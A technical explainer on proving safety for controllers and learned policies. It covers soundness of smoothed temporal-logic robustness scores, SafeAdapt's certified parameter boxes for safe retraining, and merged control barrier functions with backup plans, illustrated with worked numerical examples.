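Welikala and colleagues found that a solver can do poorly when it optimises a sound score. They optimised paths for four problems at k = 3, with 50 random initial guesses for each. The score that overestimates both minima and maxima gave the highest average true robustness on all four. On the fourth problem, its paths averaged 0.506, compared with −1.345 for the sound score of Gilpin and colleagues. On the second, the paths found with the sound score had an average true robustness of 0.150, but the score itself averaged −0.843, so it typically did not prove that these paths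 satisfied the rule.

A finished path is easy to check, because calculating its exact robustness takes a single pass through the formula. An engineer can therefore optimise whichever score works best and test the result afterwards. Soundness matters more when the engineer uses the smooth score to decide whether to accept a path, as in the red-disc example. An exact check would have rejected the path that crossed the disc, but the engineer would still have needed a better one.

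### Later scores

Some scores are sound because their sign always matches that of the true robustness, even when their value is too high. One is the arithmetic-geometric mean, which averages the margins if all are positive and averages only the violations otherwise. A mean of positive margins is never below the smallest of them, although Gilpin and colleagues describe this score as an underestimate. Another is exponential robustness, which *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses for training. For an "and" with positive margins, it can be almost twice the true minimum, but it is never positive when one of the margins is negative. The signs of these scores still match after negation, so a rule that contains negation doesn't need to be rewritten.

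The disadvantage is that a high score does not prove a large margin. In the red-disc experiment, Damera and colleagues also required every score to be at least 0.2. At one setting, a generalised-mean score, a successor to the arithmetic-geometric mean, met this requirement on a path whose true robustness was below 0.001. The two scores that never exceed the true robustness, sparsemax and the sound log-sum-exp, led to paths with true robustness of 0.248 and 0.218, respectively.

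| Score | Does a positive score prove the rule? | Does a score of 0.2 prove robustness of 0.2? | Differentiable everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp for both operators | no | no | yes |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | yes | no | no |
| Soft minimum with weighted average | yes | yes | yes |
| Exponential robustness | yes | no | no |
| Sparsemax | yes | yes | yes |

Other researchers deliberately give up soundness. *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces a score it describes as unsound but better suited to reinforcement learning. In the paper's benchmarks, this score outperformed the other scores that aggregate margins over time. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (2026) instead makes a three-valued verdict differentiable, whereas earlier methods smoothed a numerical measure of satisfaction.

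### From one path to a policy

The soundness theorem applies to a single path. Gilpin and colleagues start from one known state, choose a sequence of control inputs and prove that the resulting simulated path satisfies the rule. A policy, however, has to work from many starting states. Let ρ(x₀, θ) be the robustness of the path that a policy with parameters θ produces from the starting state x₀. A positive score from a sound surrogate proves that ρ(x₀, θ) > 0 only for the x₀ at which it was computed, whereas a hard guarantee for the policy requires ρ(x₀, θ) > 0 for every possible starting state.

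Training usually covers only a sample of starting states. Liu and colleagues, for instance, draw a batch of starting states, simulate the policy from each, and maximise the average score minus a penalty for control effort. The average can be good even if the policy fails from some of these states. Even if every sampled path satisfies the rule, paths from untested states may not. If a policy fails from 1 per cent of starting states, 300 random tests will all pass about 5 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier policies trained on robustness, which may also settle on a poor local optimum during training.

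*Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (Meng and Fan, 2023) presents a method that trains a neural network to produce paths with high robustness and adds a backup policy to keep the system safe when the network fails. On six tasks, the combination satisfied the rules more often than classical planners and other reinforcement learning methods, and ran 10 to 100 times faster than the planners. These measured success rates do not prove that the method will satisfy the rules from every starting state.

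Training a policy is also harder when rules are deeply nested. *Bridging Perception and Planning* (2025) trains a planner end to end on a smooth robustness score with sharpness k = 300. At that setting, a log-sum-exp over 100 time steps is off by at most about 0.015. To keep training manageable, the paper doesn't allow one temporal operator inside another, which rules out requirements such as "eventually reach the charger and stay there".

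Liu and colleagues try to build the guarantee into the policy. The last layer of their network solves a small optimisation problem at each step, restricting the control input to keep the path on course to satisfy the rule. They prove that the path satisfies the rule if this problem has a solution at every moment. Training encourages that condition but doesn't enforce it, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee success from a new starting state. The proof also assumes continuous control, while the implementation acts at discrete times. The method doesn't cover rules that use "or", "until" or nested temporal operators.

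Verification after training can cover all starting states. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of neural-network controllers, defines the requirement over a set of initial states and a set of allowed disturbances. Every possible trajectory must reach the goal and must avoid the unsafe states at each time step.

*Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) combines training on samples with a proof that covers every allowed start. One example is a simulated quadrotor with six adjustable parameters, including two control gains. It must never rise above 1.4 metres, must stay above 0.9 metres after the first second, and must keep its vertical speed below 0.1 metres per second after the third. Its initial position and velocity can each vary by up to 0.4 in every direction. Training uses sampled starts, one-second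 time steps and a loss that concentrates on the worst 5 per cent of cases. The verification step then computes a set containing every state the system could reach from any allowed start, at any moment, and checks the specification against that set.

The final parameters passed verification for the quadrotor and for two biological models with 14 and 18 parameters. For the 18-parameter model, however, training produced a satisfactory result from only 1 of 12 initial settings, even after 200 extra rounds. Beaudin and colleagues trained on the exact robustness because in preliminary tests smoothing it "at best did not improve, and at worst hindered" the search. To make the problem smoother, they added a small neural network to the simulated dynamics during training, with a penalty on its size. They left this network out of the verified system, so the proof does not depend on any smooth approximation.

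## When does a high probability of safe actions prove that a policy acts safely, even after further training?

Verification proves that a policy is safe for one setting of its parameters. Further training changes the parameters, so the proof no longer applies. This is a problem for a company that wants to retrain a delivery robot for a new building and keep the safe behaviour it learned in the old one. SafeAdapt (Anisimov and colleagues) proves safety for a region of parameter settings before retraining starts, then keeps every update inside that region. The surrogate in this proof is the total probability the policy gives to safe actions.

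### The threshold and its proof

Suppose a state has K actions, M of which are safe. The state is critical if at least one action is unsafe. The hard constraint is that the most probable action must be safe in every critical state. The surrogate, S, is the total softmax probability of the M safe actions. The softmax divides the logits by a temperature τ before exponentiating them, and a lower temperature gives the most probable action a larger share of the probability.

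The most probable action is safe whenever S is above M/(1+M). The safe actions then have an average probability above 1/(1+M), so at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1+M). The unsafe actions share the remaining probability, 1 − S, which is less than 1/(1+M), so none of them can be as probable as that safe action.

For the robot that approaches the pillar, steering left or right is safe and going straight on is not, so the threshold is 2/3. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, S is 0.91, which is above the threshold, so the greedy robot avoids the pillar. A lower threshold would not be sound. If left and right each have probability 0.33 and straight on has 0.34, S is 0.66 and the greedy robot hits the pillar.

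To cover many states, SafeAdapt compares the smallest S over all the critical states with the threshold for the largest M. In a grid world with four moves, a critical state can have up to three safe moves, so the threshold is usually 0.75, even for states with only one safe move, where 0.5 would be enough. Separate thresholds for each state would be just as sound and less conservative.

### Where the surrogate decides nothing

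A policy below the threshold may still be safe. If one safe action has 25 per cent and four unsafe actions have 18.75 per cent each, the greedy policy is safe, but S is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.5. (One line of the main proposition in the SafeAdapt paper states that every policy at or below the threshold is unsafe. This example, from the paper's own appendix, shows that the line is a mistake.)

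If S is below 1/(1+K−M), the policy is unsafe. The K−M unsafe actions then have a total probability above (K−M)/(1+K−M), so at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1+K−M), which is more than all the safe actions have together. Between the two thresholds, S alone doesn't determine whether the policy is safe.

| Actions (K) | Safe actions (M) | Certainly unsafe if S is below | Certainly safe if S is above |
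|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The surrogate is exact only when there are two actions. With many safe and many unsafe actions, the undecided band covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

Inside the band, a policy with a higher score can even be less safe. Anisimov and colleagues give an example with two safe actions and one unsafe one. For the robot, suppose the policy gives 45 per cent to left, 15 per cent to right and 40 per cent to straight on. S is 0.60, and the greedy robot steers left. After an update, the probabilities are 38, 23 and 39 per cent. S has risen to 0.61, but the greedy robot now drives into the pillar. The update moved probability from steering left to steering right, which doesn't affect S but made left less likely than straight on.

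This could not happen if training adjusted the logits of a single state directly. The derivative of S with respect to a logit is π(a)(1 − S)/τ if the action a is safe and −π(a)S/τ if it is unsafe, so a step along the gradient raises every safe logit and lowers every unsafe one. In a network, however, the logits share parameters with one another and with those of other states, and training also optimises for reward, so probability can move as in the example. Training a policy to increase S therefore does not reliably make it safe. SafeAdapt instead requires S to stay above the threshold.

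### The same test in terms of logits

The threshold looks specific to probabilities, but it is a comparison between two log-sum-exp functions. S is above M/(1+M) exactly when S is more than M times as large as 1 − S. Both are sums of exponentials over the same softmax denominator, which cancels. Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

τ log((1/M) Σ exp(zₐ/τ)) > τ log Σ exp(z_b/τ),

where a runs over the safe actions, b runs over the unsafe ones, and z stands for the logits. The left side is never above the best safe logit, and the right side is never below the best unsafe one. The test therefore passes only if a smooth underestimate of the best safe logit exceeds a smooth overestimate of the best unsafe one. For the robot with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the two sides are 1.62 and 0 at a temperature of 1.

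By the log-sum-exp bounds, the left side is at most τ log M too low and the right side at most τ log(K−M) too high. A policy is therefore certain to pass if its best safe logit leads the best unsafe one by more than

τ log M + τ log(K−M) = τ log(M(K−M)).

With four actions, two of them safe, the required lead at τ = 1 is 1.39. The lead is a better guide to conservatism than the threshold, which can look extreme. For a robot with 1,000 steering angles, 999 of them safe, the threshold is 0.999, but a lead of 6.9 is enough at τ = 1.

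Lowering the temperature reduces the required lead without changing what the greedy policy does, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order. At τ = 0.1, a lead of 0.69 is enough for the robot with 1,000 angles. As τ approaches zero, the surrogate accepts every policy whose highest-logit action is safe, so it is asymptotically complete.

But a very low temperature leaves almost no gradient. If there are two actions and the safe one has a logit 1 higher, the derivative of S with respect to the safe logit is about 0.2 at τ = 1 but only 0.0005 at τ = 0.1. Anisimov and colleagues use the smallest T between 10 and 1,000 at which the starting policy passes. This T must be the sharpness 1/τ, because raising τ moves S towards M/K, which is never above the threshold. If the search has to go above 10, the starting policy passes only narrowly, so the surrogate leaves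 little room for changing the parameters.

### Extending the proof to a box of parameters

The proof so far covers one policy. To cover further training, SafeAdapt builds a box by giving each parameter its own range around its starting value, and proves that every policy in the box is safe. Anisimov and colleagues call this box a Rashomon set. They compute it with a method from *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025), which calls the box a locally invariant domain.

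The proof uses interval bound propagation, which runs a network on ranges instead of single numbers. The input is fixed because it is one critical state. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies an activation function. If the weights have known ranges, interval arithmetic gives a range for each sum. Common activation functions never decrease as their input rises, so applying them to both ends of that range gives the range of the layer's output. The last layer gives each action a range that contains its logit for every policy in the box.

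For example, take a network with one hidden value and two actions, steering left (safe) and going straight on (unsafe). In a certain state, the input is 1. The hidden value is 2 times the input, the logit for left is 1 times the hidden value, and the logit for straight on is 0.5 times the hidden value. If each of these three weights can vary by up to 0.1, the hidden value is between 1.9 and 2.1. The logit for left is then at least 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, and the logit for straight on is at most 0.6 × 2.1 = 1.26, so every policy in this box steers left in this state.

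If each weight can vary by 0.2, the lower bound for left is 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44, and the upper bound for straight on is 0.7 × 2.2 = 1.54. The proof fails because the lower bound for left is smaller than the upper bound for straight on. Every policy in the box still steers left, since the weight for left is at least 0.8, the weight for straight on is at most 0.7, and both multiply the same positive hidden value. Interval arithmetic can't show this because it uses a hidden value of 1.8 for left and 2.2 for straight on.

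For larger networks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues represent each matrix of ranges by its centre and radius. The product of two such matrices A and B has centre A_c B_c and radius |A_c| B_r + A_r |B_c| + A_r B_r. Computing both takes four ordinary matrix products, so bounding the network for a whole box takes at most about four times as much computation as running it once. The formula is slightly looser than the hand calculation above, but still sound.

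S rises with every safe logit and falls with every unsafe one. Within the logit ranges, it is therefore lowest when each safe logit is at its lower bound and each unsafe logit is at its upper bound. The box may contain no policy that produces this combination, but every policy in it has an S at least this high. SafeAdapt repeats the calculation for every critical state. If the smallest result is above the threshold, every policy in the box is safe in every critical state.

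### Making the box larger

A box that contains only the starting policy is safe but allows no learning, so SafeAdapt looks for the largest box it can certify. It maximises Σ log αᵢ, where αᵢ is the distance that parameter i may move in either direction, while keeping the lower bound on S at or above the threshold. This sum is the logarithm of the box's volume, up to a constant.

The search uses a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the constraint that rises while the box violates it and falls while the box satisfies it. Gradient steps widen the ranges, and the weighted constraint narrows them again where they threaten safety. (In the update rules printed by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, both signs are reversed, so code copied from them would search in the wrong direction.)

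A search of this kind can end on a box that slightly violates the constraint, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues save boxes during the search and then test them against the exact requirement. A greedy policy passes if, in each critical state, the lower bound of at least one safe action's logit is above the upper bounds of all the unsafe actions' logits. This test involves no softmax, threshold or temperature. According to their settings, Anisimov and colleagues keep the last saved box that meets the hard requirement. With such a test, the surrogate's conservatism can still misdirect the search, but it doesn't have to limit the final certificate. The looseness of the intervals limits both the search and the certificate.

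The bounds get looser as the network gets deeper and wider. Ranges in the early layers loosen them most, because every later layer widens those ranges. In a deep network, the search may leave the early layers almost no room to change, so that only the last layers can still learn. Tighter bounding methods exist, but they take more computation.

The largest box is also not always the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the boxes that allowed the best performance on a new task appeared early in the search. Later, the search enlarged the box mainly by widening the ranges of parameters that hardly affected the output, while the important parameters stayed nearly fixed. In one test, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits one pair at a time. With an ordinary box, its accuracy on the second pair was 20 per cent. Freezing 82.5 per cent of the weights, chosen using sample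 data from the second pair, raised this to 73 per cent. Without such data, the best result was about 39 per cent. These figures varied widely between runs.

### Retraining inside the box

Once the box is fixed, any gradient method can retrain the policy. After each step, SafeAdapt clips every parameter to its range. If a weight's range is 0.9 to 1.1 and a step moves it to 1.25, clipping sets it to 1.1. The proof covers every point in the box, so it holds after every update, regardless of the new reward, the new data or the number of steps.

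The box adds computing time. For two digit tasks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured 43 seconds with a certified box, including 13 seconds to find the box, and 16 seconds with ordinary training.

A common alternative is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the training objective for moving parameters away from their old values. Each parameter's squared distance from its old value is weighted by an estimate of how much that parameter mattered for the old task. The penalty discourages harmful changes, but a large enough reward can outweigh it.

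A strict limit on how far the parameters move does not prove safety either. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) derives such a bound for language models. If the rate of unsafe answers changes by at most L per unit of distance in the parameters, limiting the distance also limits the change in the rate. The paper does not estimate L. The bound limits improvement as much as deterioration, so it shows only that the rate stays close to its starting value. If a model always picks the most probable next word, its output also changes abruptly when a different word gets the highest logit. SafeAdapt handles such jumps by checking the logits in each critical state and proving that no unsafe action can get the highest one.

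### Results on small grids

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a 4×4 grid without falling into a hole, and earns 1 for reaching the goal. In the new task, the holes are in different places. The network's input includes a task label, so it can learn different moves for the same square in different tasks. In Poisoned Apple, played on a 5×5 grid, the agent earns 1 for each safe apple and loses 1 for each poisoned one. In the new task, the apples are in different places, and the network's input has no task label.

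After ordinary training, Anisimov and colleagues trained the network directly on the labelled safe actions until its top choice was safe in every critical state, so ordinary training alone did not have to make the starting policy safe. They then retrained the network on the new task in three ways, with ten random seeds each. Before this retraining, the average reward on the old task was 1.00 in Frozen Lake and 1.96 in Poisoned Apple.

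| Environment | Retraining method | Critical states with a safe top action (old task) | Safe episodes (old task) | Reward (old task) | Reward (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Unconstrained | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Unconstrained | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
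| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, the certified box greatly improved safety on the old task without reducing performance on the new one. The averages and standard deviations fit one episode per seed. After unconstrained retraining, nine of the ten policies fell into a hole on the old task, although on average they still chose safely in 88 per cent of the critical states. The standard 4×4 *Frozen Lake* map in Gymnasium, a public library of test environments, has eight critical squares. If the old task used this map, each of these policies was wrong on just one square. A policy can therefore act safely in most critical states and still fail almost every time, because the one bad square may be on its usual route.

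The Poisoned Apple results are weaker evidence because no method led the agent to a poisoned apple on the old task. The two baselines chose an unsafe action only in critical states that their episodes never reached. SafeAdapt lost as much of the old reward as unconstrained retraining, since its constraint protects only safety. Its theorem doesn't guarantee that the box contains a policy that does well on either task.

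On larger lakes, the policy's most probable action after unconstrained retraining was safe in only about half of the critical states, and no episodes on the old task were safe. The figures for EWC and SafeAdapt follow.

| Grid | EWC: critical states safe | EWC: safe episodes | SafeAdapt: critical states safe | SafeAdapt: reward (old task) | SafeAdapt: reward (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
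| 4×4 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6×6 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 8×8 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

These lakes are laid out differently from the one in the first table. With EWC, the share of safe critical states rose with grid size, but the share of safe episodes fell, perhaps because a longer route gives the agent more chances to meet a bad square.

Both baselines earned the full reward on the new task at every grid size, so the constraint probably caused SafeAdapt's drop to 0.88 on the 8×8 grid. The drop is small and uncertain, because a single failed run would account for it. The reported standard deviation of 0.33 fits seven successes in eight runs, although Anisimov and colleagues describe ten runs. They also used the same network at every grid size, and a larger one might have done better.

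The comparison with EWC depends on how heavily EWC penalises change. Anisimov and colleagues list a single penalty weight, 5,000, so their results don't show what a heavier penalty would have preserved. Other evidence also suggests that existing methods don't reliably preserve safety during further training. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robots that repeatedly lost and regained a limb while having to stay below a speed limit. Existing methods generally failed to both preserve earlier learning and keep the robots within the safety limits. Two versions of EWC that took safety into account only partly reduced this conflict. Coursey and colleagues used limits on average cost, which are easier to meet than a hard constraint.

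### States and danger labels

SafeAdapt needs a list of critical states, which has only eight entries for the standard 4×4 lake but can grow quickly. In Poisoned Apple, the state records which apples are left, so each extra apple can roughly double the number of states. A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states. Interval arithmetic can also handle ranges of inputs, which might extend the proof to continuous states, but the bounds would be looser. Anisimov and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

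The method also needs a correct label for every action in every state. An action counts as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. An engineer can often write this as a rule, such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe", without a full model of the environment. But if the rule misses a hole, the certificate does not cover it, and the certified policy may walk into it. The labels also describe only the old task, so a robot that moves to a new building has no guarantee about hazards that exist only there.

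The labels cover only the next step, so they guarantee safety over a whole trajectory only if the agent always has a safe action available. SafeAdapt assumes that every critical state has at least one safe action, which rules out cases like a robot driving towards a wall too fast to stop in time.

Gymnasium's default version of Frozen Lake breaks this assumption because the ice is slippery. The agent moves in the chosen direction with a probability of one third, and otherwise slides to either side with equal probability. On the standard map, one square has holes to its left and right. Moving left or right from it can lead directly into a hole, and moving up or down can make the agent slide into one. All four actions are therefore unsafe, so SafeAdapt cannot certify any policy there.

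Removing that square from the list doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can slide onto it from elsewhere. Moves that risk such a slide must also count as unsafe, and working backwards this way eliminates every square below the top row except the goal. The only risk-free policy is to press "up" in the top row forever, which never reaches the goal. A hard constraint with a one-step label is therefore practical only where actions have predictable results or the agent can always retreat from danger. In those settings, one could compute the labels backwards first and then apply SafeAdapt to the result. Anisimov and colleagues similarly suggest deriving the labels from a shield, a filter that blocks actions after looking several steps ahead.

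### Policies that sample their actions

SafeAdapt's theorem excludes agents that sample their actions. For such an agent, a threshold of 0.75 still allows an unsafe action on up to a quarter of visits to a critical state, so the guaranteed chance of getting through ten such states without an unsafe action is only 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06.

Even this figure holds only if the agent samples at the temperature used in the proof. Agents usually sample at τ = 1, while the certificate uses τ = 0.1 or lower. Suppose one safe action leads the unsafe action by 0.11 and the other two safe actions are far behind. The policy passes the test at τ = 0.1, but at τ = 1 it gives safe actions a probability of about 53 per cent. The chance of acting safely in ten such states is about 0.002.

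The same method could give a useful guarantee for a policy that samples its actions, if the threshold were higher and applied to probabilities at the sampling temperature. If the probability of a safe action is at least 0.999 in each critical state, the policy has at least a 99 per cent chance of acting safely in ten of them. The box would be smaller, because every policy in it would have to be almost certain to choose a safe action in each critical state.

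*SPoRt* (2025), another approach to policies that sample, bounds a new policy's probability of breaking a safety rule by comparing that policy with a safe one. If the new policy never makes an action more than α times as probable as the safe policy does, no trajectory of T steps can become more than αᵀ times as probable, so the probability of failure can grow by at most the same factor. With α = 1.1, the factor is about 117 for 50 steps and about 13,800 for 100 steps. If the safe policy fails once in 10,000 episodes, the bound is about 1.2 per cent for 50 steps, but for 100 steps it exceeds 100 per cent and so gives no information. Anisimov and colleagues also object that this bound becomes useless over long episodes. Their own guarantee does not weaken with length, because a greedy policy with a valid certificate has no chance of choosing an unsafe action at any step.

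### Parameter boxes for language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also applied certified boxes to text classifiers built on large language models. The language models stayed fixed and turned each text into a list of numbers. The box covered only the single linear layer that classified these numbers, for example as hate speech or not. Interval bounds are fairly tight for one layer, and the certificates guaranteed a meaningful level of accuracy on the original data after training the layer on other datasets. The tests don't show that a box would be useful for a whole language model, where the bounds would pass through dozens of layers.

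The guarantee in these tests is also weaker than SafeAdapt's. It concerns average accuracy, so individual errors remain possible, and it rests on a sample of texts instead of a complete list. By a standard inequality that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use, a certificate based on 1,000 random examples needs a safety margin of about 4 percentage points for 95 per cent confidence.

A simpler idea is to find the parameters responsible for a language model's safe behaviour and freeze them during retraining. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether four published methods can identify such parameters consistently. They ran each method on ten datasets of harmful requests and measured the share of all selected parameters that appeared in all ten selections. This share was between 0.28 and 0.72 for most models and methods, but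 0.01 in one case. They could not reproduce the results of the method that selects whole layers.

The measure is strict, because a parameter missing from a single selection doesn't count. However, the overlap fell much further when Li and colleagues removed the parameters that also mattered for harmless requests, from 0.62 to 0.16 for one method on the model Llama-2-7B-Chat. Freezing the parameters found with one dataset may therefore miss many that matter for another kind of harm. A certified box doesn't require locating safety in particular parameters, but it needs labelled safe outputs for every critical state. For a language model, a state is any text it might have to continue, so no one can list every state.

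## Does safety over time survive when several barriers are merged into one?

SafeAdapt protects a whole trajectory only if a safe action is always available. The standard tool in control theory for proving that one is available is the control barrier function, which combines a margin with a limit on how fast that margin may fall. A robot usually has to meet many requirements, each with its own barrier, and engineers often merge these barriers into one with a soft minimum. Every state that the merged barrier accepts is safe, but limits on the robot's motors may make it impossible to stay within those states.

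### How a barrier keeps a system safe

Let h be a margin that is at least zero on a set of safe states. It is a control barrier function if, in every state of that set, the actuators can produce at least one control for which

ḣ ≥ −αh.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes over time, and α is a positive constant. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the edge of the set but prevents it from falling at the edge, where h is zero. If the controller always satisfies the condition, h never drops below h(0) · exp(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

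Suppose a robot can change its speed instantly, and h is its distance from a wall. With α = 1 per second, the condition limits its speed towards the wall to 2 m/s at 2 metres and 0.5 m/s at half a metre. A safety filter can enforce this limit by selecting, from the controls that satisfy the condition, the one closest to the output of a separate task controller. In the usual robot models, ḣ depends linearly on the control, so the filter only has to solve a quadratic program, which computers do quickly.

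Real robots need time to brake. A robot that can slow by at most 2 m/s each second needs 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s, so distance alone is not a valid barrier. The distance minus the braking distance, v²/(2a) for speed v and maximum deceleration a, is valid because full braking keeps it constant. For more complicated robots, such a function is hard to find. Existing methods work only for systems with few dimensions or restricted dynamics, according to *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (Safari and Hoagg, 2026).

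### What merging preserves and what it can lose

Safari and Hoagg simulated a robot among 46 round obstacles inside a square wall, with speed limits in both directions. They merged the resulting 49 margins with a soft minimum at k = 20, so the filter needs one safety function instead of 49.

Wei and colleagues prove that the merged safe set always lies inside the true one, because a soft minimum never exceeds the smallest margin. With 49 margins at k = 20, the merged margin is at most (log 49)/20, or about 0.19, below the true one. The merged set therefore excludes at most a strip about 19 centimetres wide around the obstacles and a similar band below the speed limits.

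For the system to stay inside the merged set, some available control must keep the soft minimum s from decreasing on the set's boundary. The soft minimum changes at the rate ṡ = Σ wᵢḣᵢ, a weighted average of the individual rates in which the smallest margin has the largest weight. It isn't enough for each barrier to have a suitable control of its own. Safari and Hoagg's definition of a valid group of barriers requires a single control that satisfies all the conditions at once, and they point out that actuator limits can rule out such a control.

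For example, a drone flies between two walls at a fixed forward speed of 1 m/s and can move sideways at up to 1 m/s. Each wall closes in by half a metre for every metre flown. Each wall has a valid barrier, because the drone can gain half a metre of clearance per second by moving away from that wall at full speed. But this takes it towards the other wall, and the sum of the two clearances shrinks by 1 metre per second whatever the drone does. On the centre line, the soft minimum therefore falls by 0.5 metres per second under every available control, although the drone would be safe if it could stop.

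The exact minimum fails here too, but a soft minimum can also fail where the exact one works. Suppose the walls converge but never meet, with the clearance on each side shrinking by 10 per cent of its current value per metre flown. The drone can satisfy both barriers forever by staying near the centre. At k = 10, however, the soft minimum of two equal clearances is 7 centimetres below them. If the clearances start at 1 metre, the drone leaves the merged safe set after about 27 metres, although it never touches a wall. Raising k to 100 only delays this until about 50 metres. Once the drone has left the set, a filter that relies on the merged barrier alone may have no control that satisfies its condition, and so no defined output.

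### A barrier built from a backup plan

Rabiee and Hoagg avoid the problem by accepting only states from which a known emergency manoeuvre works. Their method needs a backup controller that respects the actuator limits, and a small backup set in which this controller can keep the system forever. For a wheeled robot, the backup controller could brake to a halt, and the backup set could contain states of near standstill away from obstacles. At each update, the method works as follows:

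1. It simulates the backup controller from the current state over a fixed horizon, such as five seconds.
2. It computes the safety margin at regular times along the simulated path, and one more margin for ending inside the backup set.
3. It takes the soft minimum of all these margins. A positive value proves that the backup plan is safe at every checked time and ends in the backup set.
4. It calculates how the soft minimum would respond to each control, using the sensitivity of the simulated path to the current state.
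5. It finds the available control that does most for the barrier condition. If even this control fails the condition, the backup controller takes over.
6. Otherwise, it finds the available control closest to the desired one that meets the condition. As the soft minimum or the result of step 5 gets close to its limit, it blends this control gradually into the backup control.

Blending two available controls gives another available control because the set of available controls is convex. Rabiee and Hoagg prove that the blended control is continuous and always within the actuator limits. The merged barrier doesn't have to be valid in every state, because the backup plan covers the states where the barrier's condition cannot be met.

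An earlier method imposed a separate condition for each time it checked, but did not guarantee that a single control could meet them all. Separate conditions can also be needlessly strict because they limit how fast every margin may fall, even margins much larger than the smallest.

The safety theorem has two versions. Without an extra buffer, the system may leave the safe set between checked times, but it is guaranteed to return by the next one. With a large enough buffer, it never leaves, provided the backup plan had that much margin at the start.

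### The gap between checked points

Zhang and colleagues derive the size of the buffer for straight segments. Suppose consecutive waypoints are at most Δ apart, and the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance. Any point on the segment between two waypoints is within Δ/2 of one of them, so its margin is at most LΔ/2 below that waypoint's margin. The whole path is therefore safe if every waypoint has a margin of at least LΔ/2.

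For the distance to a pillar, L is 1, so waypoints 20 centimetres apart need a margin of 10 centimetres. On a curved path, Δ must be the length of the curve between waypoints. Rabiee and Hoagg use the version for motion over time, where Δ is the time between checks multiplied by the greatest speed at which the state can change under the backup controller.

Finer spacing reduces this buffer but, as noted earlier, adds terms that lower the soft minimum. A path of length D has about D/Δ waypoints, so the worst-case loss from both effects is about

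log(D/Δ)/k + LΔ/2.

This is smallest at Δ = 2/(kL). For a 10-metre path with L = 1 and k = 10, the best spacing is 20 centimetres and the loss is at most 0.49 metres. At k = 100, the best spacing is 2 centimetres and the loss is at most 0.07 metres.

In Rabiee and Hoagg's main example, the buffer tightens the safety constraint more than the smoothing does. They simulated an inverted pendulum with limited torque, whose angle and angular speed both had to stay below about π. With 52 margins at k = 100, the soft minimum is at most 0.04 below the true minimum. The backup plan is checked every 0.1 seconds, and the pendulum's state can change by at most about 4 units per second, so the buffer can be as large as 0.2. The runs with the full buffer were visibly more cautious than those without it.

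### Planning beyond the backup manoeuvre

A fixed backup controller can make a robot overcautious. If the backup can only brake in a straight line, the method rejects states from which swerving would have been safe. Safari and Hoagg replace the fixed manoeuvre with a plan that changes as the robot moves. In their robot simulation, 160 numbers describe the steering and acceleration for the next four seconds. The predicted path must stay in the safe set and end where the robot can still brake in time. At each update, one quadratic program chooses both the current control and the changes to the plan.

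The soft minimum merges only the 49 margins at each moment. Over the predicted time, the method uses the exact minimum and imposes a condition at each time where the margin is lowest. This avoids the loss that grows with the number of checked times, and it adds few conditions because the margin is usually lowest at only one time.

Safari and Hoagg let the planning horizon shrink so that the program always has a solution. The robot can always keep following its existing plan, because the rest of a safe path is also safe. If it reaches the end of the plan without finding a new one, it is in the backup set and can brake.

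They compared the method, called FlowBarrier, with three others on 100 tasks, pairing ten starting positions with ten goals.

| Method | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowBarrier | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Model predictive control with a backup set | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| Separate planner and backup-controller filter | 44 | 55 | 0 |
| Separate planner and ordinary barrier filter | 37 | 55 | 8 |

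(The third row adds up to 99 in the paper.) All eight violations occurred because the ordinary filter's quadratic program had no solution. The three methods that included a backup set had no violations, which suggests that the backup set, rather than the planner's design, explains the difference in safety. FlowBarrier's lead of three tasks over model predictive control is too small to mean much, but FlowBarrier also needed the least computing time of the four methods.

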